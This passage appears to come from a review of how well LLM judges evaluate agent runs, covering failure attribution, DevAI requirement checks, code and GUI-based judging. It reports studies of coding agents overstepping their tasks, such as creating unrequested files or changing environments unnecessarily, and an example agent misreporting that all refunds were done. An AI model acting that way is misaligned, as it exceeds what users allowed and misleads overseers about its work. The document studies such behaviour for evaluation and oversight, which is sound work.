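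*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have no single correct label. Its experts named different steps for the same run, as did GPT-5.1 when asked repeatedly, and several of the choices were reasonable. In the refund example, one person might blame the agent for opening the wrong policy and another for not noticing that it didn't fit. Some answers marked wrong in Who&When may therefore be defensible, so its step accuracy probably understates how useful the judges are. But this much disagreement is unlikely to explain why the judges miss more than 60% of the labels on long logs.

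### Listing every fault

A developer may want to know about every fault in a run, including those that did no harm this time. *DCFA* (2026) contrasts this aim with the search for the decisive error. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the task is to find all the faults. Its 148 records of agents researching questions or fixing software contain 841 labelled errors. The labels cover more than 20 types, from invented tool results to exceeded rate limits. In one software task, the agent printed a whole output although its instructions told it to print no more than 500 characters.

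Patronus AI's *Introducing TRAIL* reports that labelling took 110 minutes per record on average, and that the annotators agreed closely on a separate set of 63 records. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11% on naming both the type of error and its location. Length was one obstacle, since the average record had more than 200,000 tokens and the longest had 6 million.

A judge locates errors much more accurately when it assesses the record in smaller pieces. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, from May 2026, has the judge assess each part of a TRAIL record separately. It reports up to 3.5 times the location accuracy of the best earlier method, and the same model was several times more accurate this way than when it judged the full record at once. In Who&When, too, judges placed errors more precisely when they examined one step at a time.

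In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) reversed the order of labelling. Judges first flagged errors in customer-service and data-analysis runs, then people marked each flag as correct, correct in location but badly explained, or a false alarm. On a sample that all three annotators labelled, their agreement was 0.78 by Krippendorff's alpha. The table is calculated from the published counts.

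| Judge | Flags | Right place | Right place and sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 248 | 87% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 59% | 35% |

These figures are much higher than TRAIL's because people checked only the errors the judges flagged, which measures precision but not recall. Qwen3 has the highest precision, but GPT-OSS with high reasoning correctly located 362 errors to Qwen3's 216. A developer who wants to find as many errors as possible would choose GPT-OSS and accept 68 false alarms instead of Qwen3's 32.

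The judges assessed each step without seeing what followed, while the annotators saw the whole run. Judging without the later steps suits a judge that has to stop an agent before it acts, but it also led the judges to criticize steps that later turned out to be reasonable. Even when the judges located the error correctly, their explanation was often wrong, and a developer who followed it could fix the wrong thing.

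### Milestones instead of mistakes

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an agent gets through a task. Its 305 tasks involve operating desktop programs, and each has about nine subgoals that the agent must complete in order, such as creating a spreadsheet before adding a chart to it. People labelled every step of an agent's run with the subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. This took more than 5,000 hours and produced over 67,000 labels. Two people working independently agreed closely on all four questions, with kappas from 0.85 for feasibility to 0.99 for which subgoal the step was aimed at.

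The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, read each run in a single prompt that could include hundreds of screenshots. The table compares how closely this judge and a second person each matched the human labels. The first four rows use macro-F1, which gives the "yes" and "no" classes equal weight even if one is rare.

| What the judge decides | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second person |
|---|---|---|
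| Step: which subgoal is it aimed at? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Step: is that subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Step: does it make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Step: does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Average of the four step scores | 82.0 | 95.4 |
| Subgoal: did the agent complete it? | 94.1 | 95.6 |
| Run: what share of subgoals did it complete? | 93.0 | 96.0 |

The score for whole runs is 100 minus the average error in percentage points, so the judge's estimates of an agent's progress were off by 7 points on average and the second person's by 4. The judge does better on subgoals than on steps partly because a subgoal counts as completed if any step completed it, so the judge can pick the wrong step and still be right about the subgoal.

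The judge was too optimistic about whether subgoals were possible. People marked the subgoal as impossible in 15.3% of cases, for example because a menu lacked the required option, but the judge did so in only 5.1%. The same model without reasoning did so in 9.7%, so reasoning made the judge more optimistic. Progress can be ambiguous even for people, for example when a step adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug.

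The subgoals have to be completed in order, so the first unfinished one narrows the search to one stretch of the run, which the judge can usually identify. To explain what went wrong there, it would have to recognise which steps made no progress or that the subgoal was impossible. Those are the two tasks on which it falls furthest behind people.

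## How well do judges assess the stages of a software project?

Software projects have milestones that depend on earlier ones. A developer has to load the data before training a model on it, and train the model before plotting its results. Zhuge and colleagues built a test called DevAI from milestones like these and used it to argue for tool-using judges. Their tool-using judge agreed with human experts far more often than an ordinary LLM judge did, mainly because it could find and open the right files. Later studies of coding agents suggest that judges handle narrow written criteria fairly well, but struggle to tell from a long log whether an agent did everything it was told.

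### The DevAI tasks

Each of the 55 tasks asks for a small AI program and comes with a list of requirements, 365 in total. Many requirements depend on earlier ones. One task asks for a program that forecasts sales for Rossmann, a chain of shops:

| Requirement | Depends on |
|---|---|
| R0: Load the sales data in a named file | – |
| R1: Split the data into training and test sets | R0 |
| R2: Train a forecasting model of a given type and save it | R1 |
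| R3: Plot the forecasts and save the image | R1, R2 |
| R4: Save a plot that compares predicted and actual sales | R1, R2, R3 |
| R5: Generate a web page with the forecasts and plots | R1, R2, R3, R4 |
| R6: Let readers of the page explore different forecast periods | R5 |

None of the requirements covers the accuracy of the forecasts. Performance was left out on purpose because developers can easily overfit to small, well-studied problems.

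Three coding agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task. All three ran on GPT-4o and had 30 minutes per task. Three experts from the research team then decided which requirements each agent had met. Any two of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements, so they debated the disputed cases until they agreed. The judging and debate took them 86.5 hours in total.

According to the consensus, MetaGPT met 22.13% of the requirements, GPT-Pilot 44.80% and OpenHands 42.89%, counting each requirement separately. If a requirement counts only when the agent has also met everything it depends on, the figures fall to 6.55%, 28.96% and 28.68%. GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each completed one whole task, and MetaGPT completed none.

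### How the tool-using judge checks a requirement

Zhuge and colleagues designed eight modules for their judge and kept the five that worked best together. To check whether an agent had trained and saved the forecasting model (R2), the judge would go through these steps:

1. The graph module maps the project's files and the links between them.
2. The locate module picks up to five files that the requirement concerns.
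3. The read module opens them. It handles 33 formats, including images and documents.
4. The retrieve module searches the trajectory for the latest steps that involved those files, and for any errors that occurred.
5. The ask module gives this evidence to GPT-4o, which answers "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" with a short reason.

Step 4 needs a recorded trajectory, which many agents don't provide in a usable form. The team collected the trajectories by hand and tested both judges with and without them.

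The three rejected modules were planning, memory and search. Planning was unstable and produced inconsistent evidence. Memory gave the judge access to its earlier verdicts, and the team suspects that marking one requirement "satisfied" made the judge too lenient on the next. Search looked for relevant snippets of code, but the projects had only a few hundred lines, so it mostly added noise.

### Agreement with the experts

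The table shows how often each judge's verdicts matched the consensus. The first row is the baseline from answering "not met" every time.

| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not met" | 77.87% | 55.20% | 57.11% |
| LLM judge, no trajectory | 84.15% | 65.30% | 60.38% |
| LLM judge, with trajectory | 68.86% | 71.85% | 70.76% |
| Tool-using judge, no trajectory | 88.52% | 83.88% | 90.44% |
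| Tool-using judge, with trajectory | 92.07% | 86.61% | 90.16% |
| Single expert, on average | 89.34% | 84.88% | 85.70% |
| Majority vote of the three experts | 95.08% | 93.98% | 94.26% |

(The text of the published version gives 92.07% for OpenHands with the trajectory, but in its table that figure belongs to MetaGPT.)

Without the trajectory, the LLM judge's agreement on MetaGPT is 84.15%, only 6 points above the baseline. On OpenHands, its agreement is 3 points above the baseline. With the trajectory, its agreement on MetaGPT falls to 9 points below the baseline.

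The study also reports what share of requirements each judge marked as met. That share and the agreement rates are enough to calculate how often the judges made each of the two kinds of error. The table averages these rates over the three agents and counts an unmet requirement as a fault.

| Judge | Recall (unmet requirements it rejected) | False-alarm rate (met requirements it rejected) |
|---|---|---|
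| LLM judge, no trajectory | 94% | 71% |
| LLM judge, with trajectory | 77% | 40% |
| Tool-using judge, no trajectory | 87% | 12% |
| Tool-using judge, with trajectory | 91% | 13% |

Without the trajectory, the LLM judge performed much like the baseline, rejecting nearly everything, including 71% of what the agents had achieved. The tool-using judge had slightly lower recall but recognised most of the finished work.

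Seeing the trajectory helped the LLM judge with GPT-Pilot and OpenHands but made it worse with MetaGPT, where it accepted 24% of the unmet requirements with the trajectory and 8% without it. This is possibly because MetaGPT rarely saved its code, leaving an average of 0.42 code files per task. Its log could therefore contain evidence of the right work even when the required file did not exist.

### Was it the tools or the files?

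Zhuge and colleagues added the modules one at a time and measured agreement on OpenHands after each addition:

| Modules | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Ask only | 65.03% |
| + graph | 75.95% |
| + read | 82.24% |
| + locate | 90.44% |
| + retrieve (uses the trajectory) | 90.16% |

The modules that map, open and select files produced the entire 25-point gain. Adding the trajectory then changed the result by one requirement. The choice of model mattered much less than the files. When the same judge ran on four models, agreement ranged from 87.76% for Llama 3.2 to 92.95% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

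This supports giving a judge the right files, but is weaker evidence that the judge has to be an agent. With planning removed, the remaining modules presumably run in a set order, and the last one is an ordinary LLM judge with well-chosen evidence in its prompt. An evaluator could put the same files into the prompt of a fixed-context judge. Choosing the files probably matters as much as having them. The LLM judge evidently read a lot of text and still did badly. It cost nearly as much to run as the tool-using judge ($29.63 and $30.58), which the team attributes to its having no way to select relevant material.

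OpenHands may also be the wrong agent for measuring what a trajectory adds. It sometimes didn't run its files, so its log contained little feedback about them. The trajectory mattered more for GPT-Pilot. Without it, the tool-using judge credited GPT-Pilot with 39.89% of the requirements and OpenHands with 26.50%, with dependencies taken into account. The experts credited each agent with about 29%. With the trajectory, the judge credited GPT-Pilot with 30.60% and OpenHands with 28.14%. The trajectory therefore raised the agreement rate on GPT-Pilot by less than 3 points, but it cut GPT-Pilot's false lead over OpenHands from about 13 points to about 2.5.

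Small error rates also add up over a whole task. If a judge is right about 90% of requirements and its mistakes are independent, it has a 48% chance of judging all seven requirements of the sales task correctly. When given the trajectory, the tool-using judge rated three of GPT-Pilot's tasks as fully complete, whereas the experts rated one as complete.

### How good is the experts' consensus?

When given the trajectory, the tool-using judge agreed with the consensus more often than the average expert did, for all three agents. Zhuge and colleagues conclude that it could replace a single human evaluator. The comparison slightly favors the experts, because they helped write the consensus they are scored against. But one expert who was much less accurate than the others lowered the human average. The other two both beat the judge on GPT-Pilot, and a majority vote of all three experts beat it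 by 3 to 7 points on every agent.

The consensus can also be wrong, so some verdicts counted as the judge's errors may be correct. To check the consensus, the team had ten graduate students assess seven of the OpenHands projects. The students' majority vote matched the consensus on 40 of 42 requirements, and the team sided with the consensus on the other two after re-examining them.

A bigger problem is that two of the three experts never ran any code in the first round, and one of them described the method as "just eyeballing the code for correctness". These experts and the judge could all approve a program that reads well but crashes, and the study would count that as agreement. DevAI therefore can't settle whether a judge can assess a program without running it.

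The published version analyses the 36 mistakes that the tool-using judge made when assessing OpenHands. Half concerned loading or processing data. In one case, the program was required to tune its learning rate and batch size, but the judge accepted a program that set them to fixed values. In another, OpenHands had invented a dataset instead of using a well-known collection of news articles. According to the text, the judge mistook the invented data for the real dataset, but the accompanying table records the opposite verdicts.

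At $15 an hour, the experts' time would have cost about $1,300. The tool-using judge cost about 2% of that and took two hours. The saving is probably larger in practice, since few experts would work for $15 an hour.

DevAI mostly measures which milestones an agent reached, and measures little about how it reached them. Deleting an unrelated file along the way wouldn't lower an agent's score unless a requirement mentioned that file. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025), which introduces a successor to DevAI, makes the related criticism that DevAI focuses on whether programs run and produce the right kind of output, and doesn't fully assess the quality of the engineering.

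### Did the agent stay within its task?

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines what coding agents do beyond their instructions. The agent gets a simple job in a real software project, such as completing one function or deleting one file, and the test covers 11 kinds of misbehaviour. Programs detect seven of these by comparing the files with what they should be. Claude Code, for example, created files nobody had asked for in 79% of the runs where it only had to execute or test a function.

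An LLM judge decides the other four from the agent's log. Three people labelled 200 runs to check the judges, and their majority label served as the reference. The table shows the judges' agreement with that reference, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

| What the judge decides | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent read exactly the files it needed? | 96.5% (0.85) | 85.0% (0.08) | 85.0% (−0.01) |
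| Did it change its environment unnecessarily? | 92.5% (−0.01) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 74.0% (−0.01) |
| Did it waste computing resources? | 93.5% (−0.02) | 98.0% (−0.01) | 48.0% (0.01) |
| Did it follow the instructions? | 72.0% (0.37) | 68.5% (−0.12) | 70.5% (−0.03) |

Do and colleagues consider the judges reliable on the first three questions and weak on the last. They attribute most of the near-zero kappas to the rarity of violations, since a few disagreements then lower kappa sharply. They are right about kappa, but the same rarity makes the high agreement rates very weak evidence that the judges are reliable.

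When judging whether a run made unnecessary changes to the environment, such as installing packages that the task didn't need, Claude matched the human label on 196 of the 200 runs, yet its kappa is slightly negative. Its kappa would be positive if it had caught even one violation that people had also found, so it caught none. Assuming all the figures cover the same 200 runs, the three judges' results imply that people found exactly one violation and that every judge missed it. Claude also raised 3 false alarms, Gemini 14 and DeepSeek 51.

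One violation is too few to measure recall. In the labelled sample, human annotators rejected all 14 of Gemini's flags. Gemini also produced the study's main results on this question, including a violation rate of 53% for one agent, so those results may contain many false alarms, unless the annotators were too strict about what counts as a violation.

Only Gemini's result on file reading is clearly good. For that question, the judge gets a list of files and checks the log for actions that open them. Claude and DeepSeek did no better than the roughly 86% a judge would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

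Judging whether the agent followed its instructions is harder, because the judge has to track every action in a long log and decide whether together they satisfy the request. All three judges agreed with people less often here than they would have by always giving the more common label. The judges' kappas imply that at most a quarter of the runs had the rarer label, so that fixed answer would have matched people at least 75% of the time. Gemini's kappa of 0.37 still shows more agreement with people than expected by chance.

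### Smaller questions

Breaking the broad question into specific written criteria seems to help. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) tests whether agents follow written specifications, and its judge assesses both the process and the result against a rubric. On 50 tasks attempted by Claude Opus 4.8, the judge agreed with human judgments on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of 0.90. Two runs of the same judge disagreed with each other on 3.3% of the decisions, almost as often as each disagreed with the human judgments (about 3.5%).

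*ShellBench* (2026) covers everyday agent tasks, and every criterion is deliberately narrow. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with people on 250 of 278 decisions, or 89.9%, with a kappa of 0.75. It passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people marked as failed, and failed 16 of the 202 that they marked as passed. It was too strict on safety criteria, where people upheld 81 of its 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails.

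Neither of these tests used the same tasks or judges as *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, so narrow criteria may not explain the whole difference. Such criteria also don't help if none of them covers the problem that occurs.

### Commits, plans and tests

Software projects also produce intermediate work that a judge can assess separately. Commit messages, developers' short descriptions of code changes, are among the easiest to judge because the message and the change fit in the prompt. In *CommitSuite* (2026), DeepSeek V3 answered yes-or-no questions about such messages and reached a kappa of 0.849 with the final human labels. Pairs of developers reached 0.817 on average. As with GPT-4's lead over the human raters on MT-Bench, the higher score doesn't mean the judge is better than a developer.

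The main benefit of using an LLM judge is speed. For *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025), people took about six days to assess 800 commit messages. GPT-4 took less than an hour and cost about 8 cents per message. However, it sometimes gave identical messages different scores.

Judges are worse at recognising what a text only implies. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026) had a model rate 80 prompts that developers had written for AI assistants. The model's weighted kappa with human ratings was 0.53 for the amount of context and 0.43 for specificity, but only 0.32 for cues about verifying the result.

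An evaluator who uses a judge to score plans has to decide whether to show it the outcome. A good plan can fail because a server crashes, and a judge that is shown the failure may give the plan a lower score. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) therefore gives its judge only the user's goal, the available tools and the initial plan. A separate call scores whether the agent followed the plan, which requires the trajectory.

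*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) compared judges of this second kind with people, using agents that mostly answered research questions. The judge's score for how well an agent followed the plan fell in the same band as the human score in 86.4% of cases. The judge was less precise at locating individual errors. On a development set, it found 79% of the labelled errors, but only 63% of its error reports were correct.

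Tests are harder to assess because a test can run without checking anything important. Developers often measure line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute. But a test could execute every line of a refund program without checking whether the restocking fee is right. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025) points out that such measures can't show whether tests capture the business requirements, and uses an LLM judge with a rubric instead. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) describes another approach, which uses fast fixed rules to check syntax and naming, and an LLM only for readability and coverage.

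Coverage may not be a good standard for measuring how well a model judges tests. Earlier research on human-written tests found that the link between coverage and catching real bugs mostly disappeared after controlling for the size of the test suite. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) found little evidence that size plays the same role in tests written by language models, so the older result may not apply to them.

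The most direct way to judge a test is to run it on programs known to be correct or faulty. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) did this for 17 engineering problems. A test succeeded only if it accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. Of the 15 models, the one that wrote correct code most often did so in 87.1% of attempts, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. Another model had the highest success rate for tests, at 82.6%.

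A judge should not treat an agent's own passing tests as proof that the code works. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 runs in which agents had submitted incorrect programs after checking their own work. In 73.1% of these runs the tests covered too little, and in 28.5% a test contained the same error as the program. LLM judges assigned these categories using a written guide, so the percentages depend on how well the judges applied it.

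Having one agent write the code and another write the tests gave the best results in the study. On average across the problems, this set-up had an estimated 88.8% chance of solving a problem three times in a row. No set-up in which one agent did both exceeded 78.8%.

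## Can a judge tell how an application behaves without running it?

A judge can find many faults by reading a program, but some appear only when someone uses it. In tests from 2025, the best judge picked the correct one of two short programs about 82% of the time without running either. Letting a judge click through the finished application helps, but by only 3 to 5 points in the fairest comparison so far.

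### A button that works once

Suppose the online shop's staff add notes to refunds through a web form, and its Save button runs this code:

```
saving = false

on each click of Save:
    if saving: stop
    saving = true
    send the note to the server
```

The programmer added the check so that a double click wouldn't save the same note twice. But no line sets `saving` back to false, so the first click saves a note and every later click does nothing. The page shows no error, and a test that clicks once will pass.

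A judge can find this fault by reading the code if it traces two clicks instead of one. Suppose the programmer then fixes the code so that `saving` goes back to false when the server replies. A second note now gets lost only if someone clicks Save again before the reply arrives. The judge can tell from the code that this can happen, but not how often, because that depends on the server and the user.

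Running the form shows only what happens in the cases someone tries. Reading the code can in principle cover every case, but Ugare and Chandra (2026) point out in *Agentic Code Reasoning* that no method can always decide whether two programs behave identically on all inputs.

### Choosing between two programs

Running code often requires a separate environment for each project. According to *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), judging code by reading it takes fewer resources but is often less reliable and sometimes sensitive to style.

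*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 26 judges do by reading alone. It used 5,352 pairs of answers built from programming-competition problems, with one right and one wrong answer in each pair. The answers were two programs, two repairs of a faulty program, or two test cases. The judge had to choose the right one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Programs | Repairs | Test cases |
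|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only one of these four judges without built-in reasoning, did worse than the other three, including Qwen3 8B, a small model. For some judges, accuracy changed by up to 14 points depending on which answer came first. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models probably do better.

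A developer usually has one program to check, not a pair in which one is known to be correct. When Jiang and colleagues had judges score each program separately from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs tied. One judge, QwQ-32B, gave both programs the same score in 47% of pairs and scored the correct one higher in 86% of the rest.

### Checking one program against its description

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave judges a written requirement and one short program, and asked whether the program met it. They used over 700 tasks, each with a correct and a faulty version. On HumanEval, one of their three sources, the three commercial models caught 91% to 98% of the faulty programs when they gave only a verdict. They also rejected many correct ones:

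| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict, then explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% |

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons for 4,190 wrong rejections. In 48% the judge claimed the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would make the code fail. In 14% it invented a requirement, in 13% it claimed a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" instead of "at most"), and in 12% it misread the description.

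These results don't contradict Soumik's finding that reasoning before a verdict is safe, because here the judge gave its verdict first, so the explanation couldn't inform it. The longest prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no, which may have led the judge to expect something to fix.

Ugare and Chandra found that a judge was more accurate when it had to write out its evidence before giving a verdict. The judge had to decide whether an agent's bug fix would get the same test results as a fix known to be correct. It could read both fixes and the tests, but not run the project. On 200 fixes, half of them correct, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time in a single call and 87% when it could search the project's files. It reached 93% when it also had to fill in a template, stating what each fix changed and tracing what each test would do.

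In one case, the agent's fix used a function called `format` to shorten the year 476 to "76". Python's built-in `format` would have done this, and the judge without the template assumed the fix worked. With the template, the judge searched the file and found that the project defines its own `format`, which expects a date and crashes when it gets a number. Most of the errors that remained with the template came from functions the judge hadn't fully traced, outside libraries whose behaviour it guessed from their names, and real differences it dismissed as harmless.

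### Programs that pass their tests but fail in use

Jiang and colleagues, like Ugare and Chandra, treat a program as correct if it passes its tests. *PlayCoder* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives examples where that isn't enough. GPT-4o-mini wrote a version of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between pipes. The program ran without errors, but the bird flew straight through the pipes and the game never ended. MetaGPT wrote a version of the number puzzle 2048 that passed its unit tests but displayed white numbers on a white background.

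Better tests could catch some of these faults. A test could put a pipe in the bird's path and check that the game ends, although Peng and colleagues argue that tests can't cover the collisions because the pipes appear at random. The white numbers are harder to catch with a test, because one that reads the numbers from the program's memory would find the right values.

To measure how common such faults are, they had models write functions for 43 existing games and desktop programs. After the unit tests, an agent called PlayTester operated each program with mouse and keyboard and checked screenshots for broken behaviour. The table shows the share of Python tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

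| Model | Runs | Also passes the tests | Also works in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.6% | 13.0% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 | 17.5% | 10.2% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 13.8% | 8.9% | 6.7% |

The unit tests account for most of the drop from the first column to the last, which Peng and colleagues emphasise. PlayTester accounts for the drop from the second column to the third. On about a quarter of the tasks where Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests, none of its attempts worked in use, and for GPT-5 the share was about a third. These shares are rough, because one method in the full results works in use slightly more often than it passes the tests, which should be impossible under the definitions.

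PlayTester also makes mistakes. Three engineers checked 100 programs it had passed and 100 it had failed, and disagreed with 21 of the 200 verdicts. The published error rates suggest that it had failed 16 working programs and passed 5 broken ones.

### RealDevWorld: an evaluator that clicks

Bian and colleagues evaluate whole applications instead of single functions. Their RealDevWorld combines 194 tasks with an evaluator called AppEvalPilot. Half of the tasks are to build websites and similar displays, and the rest involve data analysis, games or data dashboards. Each task includes a short description, a list of features and often some files to work with. One task is to build a page of social-media links with category filters, a dark mode and a QR code.

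AppEvalPilot works in three stages:

1. A language model turns the feature list into 15 to 20 test cases, such as clicking a filter and checking which links remain.
2. An agent carries them out with mouse and keyboard, guided by screenshots and a text outline of the page.
3. The evaluator marks each case as passed, failed or uncertain, based on what the agent observed.

This takes about nine minutes and costs $0.26 per application.

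The main results, an accuracy of 0.92 and a correlation of 0.85 with experts, come from 49 applications built by Lovable, a commercial app builder. Three professional testers assessed each application, and a senior tester reviewed their work.

For the accuracy figure, the testers carried out AppEvalPilot's own test cases by hand, and its verdicts matched theirs on 92% of them. An "uncertain" verdict counted as a fail. For the correlation, they designed their own checks for each feature and marked it as working or not. The 0.85 is the Pearson correlation between their feature scores and AppEvalPilot's. (The paper's conclusion gives the accuracy as up to 87% and doesn't explain the difference.)

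The testers passed 65% of the test cases, so a judge that passed everything would have been 65% accurate. AppEvalPilot passed 74%, but only about 8% of its verdicts were wrong, so nearly all of its errors must have been faults it missed. That would mean it missed nearly a quarter of the failures (8 of every 35) and raised almost no false alarms. Its feature scores were closer to the testers', averaging 73% against their 74%.

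The next-best clicking agent, Browser-Use, had an accuracy of 0.76 and a correlation of 0.58, but it had to plan its own tests from the general requirements. Giving the competing systems AppEvalPilot's test cases improved their scores by 0.17 on average, so part of AppEvalPilot's lead comes from its test cases.

### What the comparison with code and screenshots tests

Bian and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score the same 49 applications from their source code and, separately, from screenshots. On average, the code-based scores were 2.8 times as far from the human quality scores as AppEvalPilot's, and the screenshot-based scores were 3.3 times as far. The study gives no accuracy or correlation for either method to compare with the 0.92 and 0.85.

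The judges also answered different questions. The code judge was prompted to give "minimal assessment scores" by high professional standards, with points for maintainability and security, and a feature passed only if it scored above 75 out of 100. The screenshot judge rated appearance. If the code judge had been asked only whether each feature would work, its results might have been much closer to those of the human testers.

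The experiment tests whether an agent that clicks through the application comes closer to human testers than two prompts do, one that scores code harshly and one that asks about looks. It doesn't directly test the study's claim that LLM-as-a-judge suits texts but not development processes or intermediate outputs, because AppEvalPilot itself evaluates only the finished application. Bian and colleagues also call the tool-using judge from DevAI insufficient for software with complex graphical interfaces, but the experiment doesn't include that judge.

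Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for DeepWisdom, the company behind the app builder MGX. When AppEvalPilot ranked 11 systems on 54 tasks, a version of MGX that uses the best of three attempts came first with 0.78, ahead of Lovable with 0.74. With a single attempt, MGX scored 0.60. Mingchen Zhuge, who led the DevAI study, is also a co-author, so the criticism of that judge comes partly from one of its creators.

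### The same judge with and without clicking

Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, isolate the effect of clicking better, because they give the same judge the code every time and vary what else it sees. Their first test uses 6,858 pairs of web applications for which a user had chosen the better one. These are the results with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge:

| What the judge sees | Agreement with users |
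|---|---|
| Code | 65.6% |
| Code and a screenshot | 67.6% |
| Code, a screenshot and a record of 30 actions | 69.1% |

More than half of the gain came from the single screenshot. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, neither addition made a significant difference.

In the second test, a judge decides whether a game meets a specific requirement, such as the player being able to stand on platforms. A judge that explored only the code was right 77.0% of the time, and one that could also use a record of the game being played was right 81.6% of the time. But 323 of the 412 requirements were broken, so always answering "broken" would be right 78.4% of the time. If the published accuracy is a simple share of all 412, the code-only judge did slightly worse than always answering "broken", and the judge with the gameplay record did only about 3 points better. The faults came from users' complaints, so someone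 had noticed each one while playing.

Clicking made a larger difference when an agent used the judge's feedback to repair the games. The agent fixed 75.5% of the broken requirements within five attempts when the judge could click, compared with 55.4% when the judge's feedback came from code alone.

### What clicking misses

*GUITestScape* (2026) tests agents that look for faults in phone apps, and labels whether the agent reached, triggered and detected a fault. To catch the broken Save button, an agent has to open the form, save two notes without reloading the page, and notice that the second is missing. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it finds the fault in about half of its attempts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

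An agent can't try every path. AppEvalPilot's instructions limit it to the main features, and if one social-media link works, it may assume that similar ones do too. This saves time, but the agent would usually miss one broken link among five. Similarly, the Save button would pass a test case that saves a single note.

Interfaces that change quickly cause other errors. In a space-shooter game, the screen had already changed by the time AppEvalPilot acted on what it had seen. PlayTester takes its screenshot one second after each action, so it can miss changes that last less than a second. Four of the 43 PlayCoder projects had faults that PlayTester couldn't catch, such as a bug that appears only above 60 frames per second or a crash after two minutes of play.

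Sometimes the agent finds a fault and still passes the application. AppEvalPilot counted three songs in a playlist that should have had 10 to 15, and accepted it. A stronger model may help. *WebCompass* (2026) compared an agent-based judge's scores for newly generated web pages with human scores. The correlation was 0.93 when the judge ran on Claude Opus 4.5, at a cost of about $4.66, and 0.76 when it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, at about $1.02.

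The test cases can also be wrong. One required that clicking a paper's title open its details page, but the application opened that page from a "read more" link, so AppEvalPilot failed a feature that worked. Missing test cases are harder to notice. The 0.92 can't reflect them because the testers repeated only the cases AppEvalPilot had written, but the 0.85 partly does because the testers designed their own cases for that figure. If similar models write the application and the test cases, they may also misread a requirement in the same way, much as some agents in Hamdi and colleagues' study wrote tests with the same error as their programs.

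Reading the code can fill some of these gaps. For example, a judge can notice that nothing sets `saving` back to false, even if no test case clicks the button twice.

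## Do judges that gather their own evidence overcome these limits?

Some judges click through applications, query databases, open files or search the web to gather evidence that their prompts don't contain. On AJ-Bench, a test built for such judges, tools raised the scores of two models by about 13 points out of 100, but both models still judged many failed runs successful. Tests, end-state checks, procedural rules, human reviewers and these judges all miss different faults. Some recent designs therefore have a program measure what happened and use a language model only to interpret it.

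### Choose a check, observe, update, decide

In their survey, You and colleagues describe a tool-using judge as a loop:

check: a_t ~ π(· | s_t)

observation: o_t = Ω(a_t)

update: s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)

verdict = g(s_T)

Here s_t is the material the judge has after t checks. At the start, this is the same material a fixed-context judge receives. The policy π chooses the next check, Ω carries it out and returns the result, and u adds the result to the material. After the last check, g turns all the material into a verdict.

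Suppose the online shop recalls a batch of kettles that it sold in 40 separate orders, and asks an agent to refund each order once. The agent reports that it has refunded all 40. A judge with access to the database might proceed like this:

1. It counts the orders from the recalled batch and gets 40.
2. It counts the refunds for those orders and also gets 40.
3. Equal totals don't rule out a double refund, so it counts the different orders among the refunds and gets 39.
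4. It lists the number of refunds for each order, finds one order with two and one with none, and fails the run.

A judge with access to the database would still have passed the run if it had stopped after step 2. Besides having access, a judge has to choose the right checks and run enough of them.

The survey's definition includes judges that follow a fixed sequence of checks, so the DevAI judge qualifies even if its modules always run in the same order. A panel qualifies if one judge re-examines another's reasons, but not if its members only repeat the same overall scoring and then vote.

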